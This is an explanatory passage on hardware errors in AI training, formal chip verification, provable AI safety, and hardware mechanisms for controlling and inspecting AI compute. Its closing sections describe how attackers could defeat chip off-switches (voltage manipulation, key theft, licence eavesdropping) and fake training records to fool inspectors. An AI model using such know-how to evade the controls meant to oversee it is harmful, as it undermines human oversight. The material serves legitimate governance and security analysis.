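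Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column (11, 15) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, so the check passes. If the GPU returned 51 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 94, and the mismatch would show which row was wrong. Two errors in the same row can cancel out, but that should be rare.

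For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 17 million, plus some additions.

Rounding makes hardware errors hard to detect. Language models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only every second whole number, so each result may be off by up to 1. If the rounding errors are independent, adding up a row of 4,096 such results typically gives a total rounding error of about 37. A hardware error of 20 in one of the numbers would therefore be indistinguishable from rounding in the sum.

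Lei and colleagues get around this by adding up the rows before rounding. GPUs keep running totals in a 32-bit format while they multiply, and convert to 16 bits only at the end. In tests with artificial errors, checksums based on the rounded results worked equally well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. But engineers can use the unrounded totals only if they control the multiplication program. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) objects that most of these multiplications run in the GPU manufacturer's closed libraries, which a separate checking program can't modify.

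When a checksum looks suspicious, Aegis saves the inputs to that part of the calculation and repeats it when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports an error only if the two results differ. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, the system slowed training by an average of 1.6 to 2.4 per cent, depending on how many of the multiplications it covered. In production, where it checked only a sample, the slowdown was 0.86 per cent.

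### Comparing work that the GPU repeats anyway

Training programs already compute some intermediate results twice, because they discard them to save memory and recompute them when needed. A healthy GPU should produce exactly the same bits both times, so Aegis reduces each set of results to a short fingerprint and compares the two. This method detected 12 of the 18 incidents. It covers more kinds of operation than the checksum does, and rounding doesn't affect the comparison because both calculations round in the same way.

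However, a GPU that makes exactly the same mistake twice will pass. This may partly explain why every incident Lei and colleagues found was intermittent. Zheng and colleagues found defective GPUs that went wrong in every repetition, and catching those reliably requires comparing their results with another GPU's.

### Deterministic replay

In deterministic replay, engineers rerun a computation with the same inputs and order of operations, so that healthy hardware gives identical bits. ByteDance uses it to find broken GPUs, though people can also use it to check what somebody else claims to have computed.

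The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result because it rounds after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first, since the 1 is lost in rounding, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and a failed network card can change that order across a whole cluster. Zheng and colleagues therefore fixed the random numbers, the program used for each operation, and the order in which GPUs combine their results. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 per cent.

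When a training run behaves strangely, their system, SDCHunter, works as follows:

1. It goes back to a recent saved state and divides the cluster into two halves, which process the same data.
2. It compares fingerprints of the results at a few points where groups of GPUs exchange data. If the halves disagree and it is unclear which is right, a third set of healthy machines repeats the work and settles the matter by majority.
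3. Engineers remove the group of GPUs that disagrees and restart the training on the others. This takes fewer than 100 replayed steps and less than an hour.
4. The system replays the same work on the suspect group and on a healthy group, this time with fingerprints at every layer of the model. The earliest difference identifies the faulty GPU, usually within another hour.

Comparing fingerprints at only a few points adds less than 4 per cent to the running time, while taking them after every operation would add 684 per cent. Such close monitoring can also hide the fault because it changes the timing. On two of the defective GPUs, it made errors less frequent.

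SDCHunter starts only when someone has noticed a problem, such as a crash or a jump in the loss, but 15 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found caused no visible failure. An operator therefore needs something like Aegis running all the time, and replay to track down the cause.

### Which errors fade and which last

Researchers cannot easily tell from a real incident how much an error harmed training, because they don't know how the training would have gone without it. Several teams have therefore trained small models with deliberately introduced errors and compared the results with error-free runs.

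Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions and the program calculates the loss. In the backward pass that follows, the program calculates the gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss. When training uses many GPUs, the program averages their gradients before it updates the weights, so one GPU's error affects the whole model.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent (which sets its size) and seven for its digits. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. Flips in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while flips in the backward pass did more damage because the errors went directly into the weights.

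The team then concentrated the faults in the most harmful places, with about one every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the affected models were about as good as error-free models had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, a loss of 30 to 40 steps per fault. When the program checked for unusually large updates and recomputed any suspicious step, the models ended up as good as the error-free ones, and training slowed by about 1 per cent. But the researchers switched the faults off during the recomputation, whereas a real defective GPU might keep producing them.

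Errors that barely change the loss at first can do more lasting harm than errors that make it jump. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small models during 1 per cent of the training steps. Errors in many parts of the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others, left the largest difference at the end. These errors hardly changed the loss at first, so a program that monitors only the loss would miss them.

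Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice and use checks that need less computation elsewhere. They also protect gradients by scaling them so that fewer exponent bits are 0. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, sometimes enormously, while flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller, which usually does less harm. For example, a gradient of about 2⁻²³ has the exponent bits 01101000, and multiplying it by 2¹⁵ changes them to 01110111. The program divides by 2¹⁵ again before it updates the weights. Together, the protections slowed training by 1.65 per cent on one model and 6.76 per cent on another. The tests used one-off errors, whereas the faults at ByteDance kept coming back.

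### Lasting faults and number formats

Tyagi and colleagues studied persistent faults. They simulated defects in the design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded the resulting patterns of wrong numbers, and reproduced those patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Each run had one faulty GPU out of 16. Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1 per cent of normal quality. Faults that occurred in 1 per cent of the training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on quality, and faults that began early in training did more harm than those that began later.

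This seems to contradict the lasting damage that Altenbernd and colleagues saw with a fault every 100 steps. But they deliberately picked the worst bits and operations, while Tyagi and colleagues sampled from the whole range of simulated defects. The two teams also disagree about the forward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found serious harm there, probably because their simulated defects could corrupt whole blocks of numbers at once.

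The runs that went wrong failed in different ways. In some, the loss jumped repeatedly until the training collapsed. In others, it settled at a slightly higher level without triggering an alarm. Some had a normal loss throughout, but their weights drifted further and further from those of the error-free model, and they scored somewhat lower on two tests of language understanding.

The number format affected which of these happened. The table gives the results for the smaller model. FP16 is a 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits than bfloat16 and more bits for digits. FP8 has eight bits.

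| Format | Quality within 1% of normal | Finished with changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because nearly all the FP8 runs that finished were of normal quality. But FP8 runs also crashed two and a half times as often as FP16 runs. On these figures, an operator who mainly wants to avoid interruptions would prefer FP16. One who worries more about damage going unnoticed should prefer FP8, because a crash is hard to overlook. The models had at most 355 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3, and it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for models that large.

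Most training programs already skip a step if the loss is NaN or infinity. In these experiments, this precaution turned many crashes into brief disturbances, but it only catches errors that produce such values. Tung and colleagues simulated defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and found that only 1 per cent of 600 million corrupted numbers were NaN or infinity. Half were zeros, partly because the simulated memory initially contained zeros and some defects stopped the GPU from writing to it. The rest were ordinary numbers with the wrong value.

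## What a mathematical proof shows about a physical chip

ByteDance's engineers could remove a faulty GPU because the fault was in that one chip, but a design mistake is in every copy. Tests may miss it, because a 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which can cover every pair at once. The proof is about a description of the chip, so it applies to the silicon only if that description is accurate, which is the model premise of worst-case design.

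### Proving that an adder adds

A simple 32-bit adder is a row of 32 small circuits, one for each binary digit. Each circuit takes a digit from each number, a and b, and a carry, c, from the circuit to its right. It produces a sum digit, s, and a new carry, d. The circuit is correct if

a + b + c = s + 2d

Each input is 0 or 1, so there are only eight cases to check. Now suppose that the first n circuits work together correctly. If A and B are the numbers formed by the last n digits, S is the n-digit result and c is the carry, this means that

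A + B = S + 2ⁿc

The next circuit takes one more digit from each number, which adds 2ⁿa and 2ⁿb to the left side. The total is S + 2ⁿ(a + b + c), and by the first equation this equals S + 2ⁿs + 2ⁿ⁺¹d, the correct result for n + 1 digits. Since one circuit adds correctly, it follows by induction that an adder of any width does too.

The proof assumes that every gate follows its logical rule and has finished before anyone reads the answer. It does not mention volts or picoseconds. To get from the instruction that a programmer writes to a piece of silicon, engineers use a chain of descriptions, each more detailed than the last:

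| Description | How it represents an addition | What links it to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The sum of two stored numbers replaces one of them | Proof |
| Blocks | An arithmetic unit adds two words, and a register stores the result at the next tick | Proof |
| Gates | About 160 gates turn 64 input bits into a sum and a carry | Voltage and timing margins |
| Transistors | Voltages and currents change over some picoseconds | Measurements of real transistors |
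| The chip itself | Electrons move through silicon and metal | |

A formal proof shows that one description of a chip always behaves as the next, more abstract one requires. Below the level of logic gates, engineers rely on voltage thresholds and clock margins rather than proof, and only measurement can show whether real transistors meet them.

### VIPER, a processor sold as proved correct

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research centre of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a 32-bit microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations. It was deliberately simple, with few instructions and no way for outside signals to interrupt a program, and it stopped when it detected an error. Promotional material said that it came with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

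Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who had carried out the most rigorous of the VIPER proofs, quoted the advertisement in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) and explained how much less anyone had proved than it claimed. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review of the project for NASA, reached the same conclusion.

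VIPER's designers described it at four levels. The top level gave the effect of each instruction. The "major state" level divided an instruction into phases, such as fetching it or reading memory. The third level described the blocks, and the fourth described the gates.

| Link | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | A hand proof, then a machine-checked proof | Complete, after corrections |
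| Top level to blocks | A machine-checked proof | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation | No proof that it covered every case |

One of the designers had proved by hand that the major states matched the top level. Cohn redid the proof with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The work took six months and over a million elementary steps, and it showed that the hand proof was wrong. In the major-state description, for example, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Cohn corrected the description and completed the proof. But both levels used the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not show that VIPER adds correctly.

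The blocks did include the arithmetic, and Cohn worked out what they would do for each instruction, but did not finish proving that the results matched the top level. For addition, the top level extended both words to 33 bits, added them and kept the lowest 32 bits of the sum, while the blocks added the words without extending them. The results agree because extra digits on the left cannot affect the digits to their right. Other cases were much less clear, and the proof needed a library of small theorems about strings of bits, which nobody had yet built.

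The designers compared the blocks with the gates using a shortened form of exhaustive simulation. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test can replace several. They ran more than 6,000 such tests and found errors that ordinary simulation would probably have missed, but they never proved that the tests covered every case. The complete arithmetic unit was too large for the method, so they tested it in eight 4-bit pieces and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole. In 1989 they checked a later version of the chip with a better program. John Kershaw, the project leader, wrote in a foreword to the NASA report that the program confirmed everything except some comparison circuits that were too large for it.

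Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER's designers had verified it by extensive simulation and informal checks, as engineers traditionally do, but not formally. They were not entirely neutral, since they compared VIPER with a rival line of processors that Hunt had started. However, Kershaw did not dispute the gaps, and wrote that he was confident in the chip for other reasons. MacKenzie (1991) argued in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy involved a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". Cohn used the word for a sequence of valid steps in an explicit logic, while the people who advertised VIPER evidently counted simulation and careful argument as well.

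### Cohn on what "verified" can mean

Cohn argued that even with every link completed, the proof would not have covered what the designers intended, which is in their heads, or the physical chip, which people can observe and measure but cannot prove anything about. A proof connects two written descriptions, and either may be wrong.

VIPER's top-level formal description did not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond, so a fully proved VIPER could still have reset incorrectly. The description also left out negative numbers, although the chip was supposed to stop when a sum became too large to store. In 32-bit signed arithmetic, for example, 2,147,483,647 + 1 comes out as −2,147,483,648. A programmer could not have used the description to prove that VIPER would stop in such a case.

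People can also make mistakes when translating a design into logic. The designers had specified the blocks partly as a drawing, and Cohn had to guess some connections from the names of the wires. In the first attempt, Cohn swapped two names and then deduced plausible results from the wrong circuit. Cohn found the mistake much later, and only by chance.

A correct theorem holds only under certain conditions. For VIPER, these included that nobody reset the chip during an instruction and that the memory responded in time. Such conditions are normal, and the theorem includes them, but an advertisement can easily leave them out. Cohn therefore wanted anyone who called a chip "verified" to say which levels the proof linked, which features it left out and what it assumed.

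Cohn, who disclaimed any expertise in reliability, guessed that this kind of correctness contributed only slightly to the safety of real systems. VIPER's designers seem to have taken a similar view. Kershaw wrote that they had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right. They added check bits and self-tests, and let two chips run together so that their outputs could be compared. Paired chips still needed a correct design, since both would share any mistake in it. The designers also had a second gate-level design made in a different technology, in case the design software or the factory introduced errors that no proof covered.

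### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer had argued in *Program verification* that proofs could never guarantee what a computer would do. The target was proofs about software, but the argument applies at least as well to chips. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, repeats a summary in three steps:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
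2. Such a guarantee is possible for an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure that no machine can execute. It is not possible for a program that a machine can execute.
3. People who try to guarantee reliability when no guarantee is available will gain little and may lose a great deal.

Fetzer accepted this summary on condition that the first step described the aims of verification's supporters. Ten of those supporters said it did not, in a letter to the journal titled *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They denied that the field had ever promised an absolute guarantee and called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered by citing C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Taken literally, that is false, because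 the text does not show whether a memory cell is broken. The first step therefore accurately described Hoare's sentence and VIPER's advertising, but not the views of researchers as careful as Cohn. Fetzer acknowledged, with some surprise, that Cohn nonetheless rejected his analysis.

The second step relies on a difference between theorems and physical systems. We can be certain of a theorem because it follows from axioms, but we learn about a running computer from experience, which can always mislead us. According to Barwise, three critics replied that the gap between a physical AND gate and the logical function is too small to matter. They are right about most gates, but the gap does matter for the faulty ones in a data centre.

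Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a quicker refutation. Anyone can prove in one line that a real program on a real machine meets a specification that is true whatever happens, so it is possible to verify a physical program. This works against the most literal version of Fetzer's claim, but it depends on a specification that places no requirements on the machine. If the specification requires a particular output, a broken transistor can make the machine violate it. Fetzer's second step seems right if "guarantee" means mathematical certainty.

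The third step does not follow. Barwise points out that every use of mathematics in the physical world has the same gap between a model and the thing it describes, and that models of computers are better than most. Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who works on theorem provers, made a similar point in 2025 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He notes that Newton's laws fail for electrons and black holes but were accurate enough to land people on the Moon.

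Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants proofs to replace testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions they have proved correct, still test the code that the proof takes for granted, measure speed, and check that the functions do what users wanted. Testing alone would be worse. An experienced driver can judge an ordinary car from a short drive, but Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. He thinks the evidence suggests that bugs in such systems turn up in the unverified parts and not in the verified ones.

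This is a strong reply to the third step, but Paulson treats Fetzer's criticism as if it applied only to people who would give up testing. It also applies to VIPER's advertisers, who did not propose to give up testing but still told buyers that something had been proved about a physical chip.

### Does worst-case design close the gap?

No chip matches an exact description. Suppose a signal must pass through 20 gates within 300 ps, and a proof assumes that each gate takes exactly 10 ps. The theorem does not cover a chip with one gate that takes 10.1 ps, so it probably applies to no real chip.

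A worst-case proof assumes only that each gate takes at most 14 ps. The total delay is then at most 280 ps, and the theorem covers every chip whose gates meet the limit. This assumption is also much easier to support by measurement than an exact delay. An instrument accurate to 0.5 ps can't show that a gate takes exactly 10 ps, but a reading of 12 ps shows that it takes less than 14 ps.

A chip may contain a billion gates, but they come in a limited number of kinds, so engineers can measure each kind across its range of voltage and temperature. The proof covers the enormous number of ways gates can combine. Engineers still need evidence that each gate on a given chip is as good as the ones they measured. Factory tests miss some defective chips, and a proof of the design cannot detect them.

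The theory that predicts the delays may also be slightly wrong. If engineers can put a limit on its error, they can treat the error as one more uncertain parameter. Suppose that predictions for a set of test chips were never more than 5 per cent too low. Adding 5 per cent to 280 ps gives 294 ps, which still meets the deadline. An error of 8 per cent would give 302 ps, which misses it. The 5 per cent limit is an assumption of the proof. The only evidence for it comes from the test chips, and later chips may differ from them.

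An effect that the description leaves out is harder to deal with, because someone has to discover it before the designer can account for it. In a simple model of computer memory, a cell changes only when the computer writes to it. But in real, densely packed memory, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. Even a proof that the memory is correct for every voltage and temperature in a very wide range would not cover Rowhammer, because the activity of neighbouring rows is not among the proof's parameters.

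Worst-case design therefore answers Fetzer only in part. It still assumes that the chip lies within certain limits and that the list of parameters is complete, and both are claims about the physical world. But evidence can strongly support the claim about limits, whereas the claim that a chip matches its description exactly is almost certainly false.

### Provable safety for AI

Verified chips served as a model for some early ideas about making advanced AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers in the field, wanted an AI that could rewrite its own program and prove each rewrite correct. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, quotes a 2005 comment by Yudkowsky. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that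 a machine can check the whole proof if people choose the intermediate steps.

Small risks add up over many rewrites, as they do over the many parts of a large machine. Proof is attractive because its steps don't add risk in this way. As Yudkowsky put it, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten steps.

A proof checker with sound logic can still accept a bad proof if it runs on a faulty processor, so it makes sense to repeat the check on other machines, which takes little effort. The rewritten AI also has to run on physical chips for as long as people use it, and the chips' errors accumulate over that time.

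In the MIRI article, Luke Muehlhauser gives two reasons why no proof can make a system completely safe. The formal requirements may not capture everything that people care about, and the proof may contain a mistake. Both have happened in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that reading messages in a new code was as hard as factoring large numbers. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the code much more easily by tricking the owner into decoding a chosen message, and the proof did not cover such attacks. In 2007 researchers published a signature scheme with a four-page proof of security, and two years later others broke the scheme and found an error in the proof.

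Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that checks a proof before it acts. A GPU, for instance, would run a program only if the program came with a proof that it obeyed certain safety rules. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for one widely used proof language takes about 300 lines of code.

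They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. But a "model" in this theorem is a mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, so a safety proof rules out violations only in devices that fit its assumptions. If an axiom limits each gate's delay to 14 ps and a worn gate takes 15 ps, the chip is not a model of the axioms and may do something that the proof rules out.

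Tegmark and Omohundro list as an open problem how to limit the error when engineers treat a physical device as a computation, and how to translate those limits into limits on the device's behaviour. Critics doubt that anyone can do this well enough. They object that physical models yield estimates, that nobody knows the starting conditions exactly, and that a proof about an approximation does not guarantee how the real device will behave. It is also hard to tell whether a given machine is the one that the proof describes.

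Omohundro has replied that engineers already use approximate theories and design rules to build bridges that last for centuries. A computer could check a proof that a new bridge follows all the rules, so the public would no longer have to trust the engineer on that point. Where certainty is impossible, the theorem could give an upper limit on the probability of failure. Physical assumptions that nobody can derive could go into the proof as explicit axioms for others to examine. He also describes the main goal as secure software, chips and infrastructure, which is more modest than predicting everything an AI might do.

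The bridge example has a weakness, because design rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a way without breaking any of the rules, and an adversary could probably do the same to a chip by finding gaps in the model of it.

For ordinary faults, the critics' objection is weaker for chips than for most physical systems, because engineers design gates with margins so that a simple logical description will fit them. The human body, by contrast, was not designed to be easy to model. Even a rough estimate of a gate's delay can show that the delay is below the limit. Still, "provably impossible" is too strong for anything a physical device might do.

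### When proofs become cheap

Cohn needed six months to prove the link between two of VIPER's four levels. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such work much faster, and cited a system from 2022 that could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in one large library. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs of very difficult theorems, so the effort of finding proofs is now a much weaker reason to leave a chip's logic unproved.

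Proofs that took little work to produce would have closed several of VIPER's gaps, including the missing theorems about strings of bits and the unproved arithmetic unit. They would also have helped with the specification, but only if someone had thought of which properties to try to prove. Designers could have tried to prove, for example, that a reset always leads to the same starting state, or that the overflow signal appears exactly when a sum is too large. The attempt would have failed at once because the specification covered neither resets nor signed numbers, and the designers would have learned what to add.

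A standard format for proofs would make it easier to guard against faulty ones. Cohn describes K. Hanna's suggestion that researchers agree on such a format, so that a program at one site can check a proof produced at another. Kershaw likewise recommended a separate proof with different tools, in case the software that generated a design was faulty. If several independent checkers on different machines accept the same proof, an error in the logic is unlikely to be the reason if the chip fails.

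Suppose a new design has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious logical mistake and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a physical effect its designers overlooked. The total risk is about 1.1 per cent. A correct proof, from a complete specification down to the gates, removes the first risk and cuts the total about elevenfold, to 0.1 per cent. Further proofs of the same theorem would not lower it any more. To reduce the remaining risk, engineers have to build test chips, run them at the limits of temperature and voltage, and look for behaviour that the model used in the proof does not predict.

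## Checking AI hardware when someone may want it to fail

Engineers push test chips to their limits to find and remove unexpected behaviour, but an attacker may run the same search to find behaviour to exploit. The interference premise of worst-case design is that nobody deliberately pushes a product outside its envelope. Ordinary margins do little to support this premise, because engineers size them by how often bad conditions coincide by chance, and an attacker can create those conditions deliberately.

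Suppose a 32-bit adder gives a wrong sum for just one of its 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. A program that added random numbers a billion times a second would take centuries, on average, to hit that pair. Most buyers would accept that risk, but someone who knows the pair can enter it at any time. Redundancy also loses much of its value against an attacker. If three voting processors share a design, an attacker who finds an input that defeats one can probably use it to defeat all three.

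An attacker can also make the other four premises false. Tampering with the power supply can take a chip outside its envelope, and an attacker can make the model premise false by exploiting an effect that the designers never modelled. A dishonest factory can alter the design, and a hostile owner can age a chip early by running it too hot. Records of past temperatures, or tests on a few chips from each batch, are weak evidence of whether any of this has happened.

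The design rules in Omohundro's bridge example are also not robust to adversarial optimisation, a deliberate search for their gaps, as one critic objected. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and so wanted proofs that cover every action open to a given class of attacker. Such a proof needs a complete list of those actions, and chip designers have missed important ones before.

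### Disturbed memory and manipulated voltage

Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which parts of memory each may change. This works only if using one part of memory doesn't change the others. Rowhammer, in which heavy use of one row of memory cells flips bits in an adjacent row, broke that assumption. Ordinary programs seldom cause such flips, but a hostile program can cause them deliberately, and an error-correcting code designed for rare, independent flips may not correct them. Memory makers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. Researchers bypassed some early versions, and a 2024 update to the DDR5 memory standard added a count of how often each row is used.

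Designers assume that a chip's supply voltage will stay within specification, and the guardband covers the brief voltage drops that the chip's own activity causes. Someone who controls the supply can exceed any guardband, and may be able to cause an error just when the chip is checking whether an action is allowed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) lists three countermeasures: circuits that detect the disturbance and withdraw permission to run, checks at random moments, and many separate checks instead of one.

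### Margins measured in effort

Designers can still build in a safety margin against attackers, but they have to measure it in the time, money and skill that an attack requires. They can add margin by using tamper-resistant cases, or by placing security circuits so close to essential ones that altering the security circuits risks ruining the chip.

Adding a few bits to a secret key greatly increases its safety margin. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it, and doubling the key's length squares the number of guesses. Doubling the strength of a steel strap, by comparison, takes about twice as much steel. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 60-bit key takes 13 days, and trying every 128-bit key takes about 10 billion billion years.

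This margin covers only guessing. If someone finds a mathematical short cut, breaking a 128-bit key may take no more work than guessing a 60-bit one, and the model's premise has failed. Cryptographers therefore keep a reserve against short cuts too. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten repeated rounds when the key is 128 bits long. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version with fewer rounds, found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, that version had seven rounds, leaving three of the ten in reserve. In about 60 hours, the model also found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. Neither attack affects systems in use.

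In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat, and the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. They have not described the weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell whether longer keys would have helped.

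The US National Security Agency has also urged other organisations to move faster. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes its warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A cipher's safety margin must therefore last beyond the time the cipher is in use, because a cipher that fails in 2030 can expose a message sent in 2026.

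### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie proposes an off-switch for AI chips that thieves or smugglers might obtain. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would work as follows:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
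3. The block checks the signature and raises its usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on.
4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing some essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the circuits those blocks control. If altering one block takes an hour on a specialised machine, unlocking 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 100 million hours of machine time, or more than 11,000 years.

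Altering one block does not affect the others, so the blocks are nearly independent against this kind of tampering. A shared mistake could still defeat all of them, because blocks of the main design use the same circuit and accept signatures from the same authority. If someone steals the authority's key or learns to forge its signature, every block will accept the forgery, however many there are.

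Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, with different kinds of cryptography or none, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If each of three designs has a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. But the flaws would probably be somewhat related, since one company might design all three and one factory would make them.

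The safety margin of the design without cryptography shrinks with each licence. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper may know half the bits and would have to guess only about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. Trying all 2²⁵ possibilities would take about a year at one guess a second.

Adding blocks raises the risk that an honest user's chip will fail. If each block has a one in a million chance of locking by mistake over five years, a chip that needs all 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of failing. That is about 230 FIT, more than half the rate at which ByteDance's engineers found faulty GPUs. A chip could tolerate a few locked blocks, but then an attacker would have fewer to defeat.

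The worst failures would affect every chip at once. After a power cut, a whole data centre would need new licences. If the authority permanently lost its key, the chips would stop working for good. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies of the key and issuing licences that last for days. Both measures help honest users, but a backup could also be stolen, and a longer licence gives a thief more time.

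### Re-running a sample of the work

An off-switch controls who may use a chip, but not what they compute with it. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to check each other's data centres, and customers may want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. ByteDance replays its own training to find broken GPUs, and an inspector could replay an operator's computations in a similar way to catch lies about them.

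The operator must commit to a record of the work before learning which parts the inspector will check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. Later the inspector picks some hashes, the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, and computers there repeat the work.

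Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical fibres give the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The team has designed this device but not yet built it.

If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

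| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The first two numbers are also the numbers of test pieces needed for B-basis and A-basis strength values, because the calculation is the same. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1 per cent of records are false, and 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of records makes no difference, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

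Random sampling also takes away a cheating operator's main advantage, which is knowing which records the inspector will check and putting the false ones elsewhere. If the inspector chooses at random after the commitment, a false record is equally likely to be checked wherever the operator puts it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checking a training run by re-running the steps between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring saved states. If a run has 10,000 such intervals and 1 per cent of them are false, 299 checks will probably find at least one, using about 3 per cent of the original computation. But if an operator joins pieces of two different training runs and presents them as one, only the interval at the join is false, and 299 checks would find it just 3 per cent of the time. The remedy is to run a test that needs little computation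 on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights.

A perfect match doesn't prove that the program does what it is claimed to do either. Baker and colleagues warn that "training" code could merely copy in weights computed elsewhere, which would give the same result every time. An inspector can make such tricks much harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, but researchers have done only limited tests of these defences.

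The inspector's computers also need access to the operator's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this a major downside, because such code could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

### What rounding can hide

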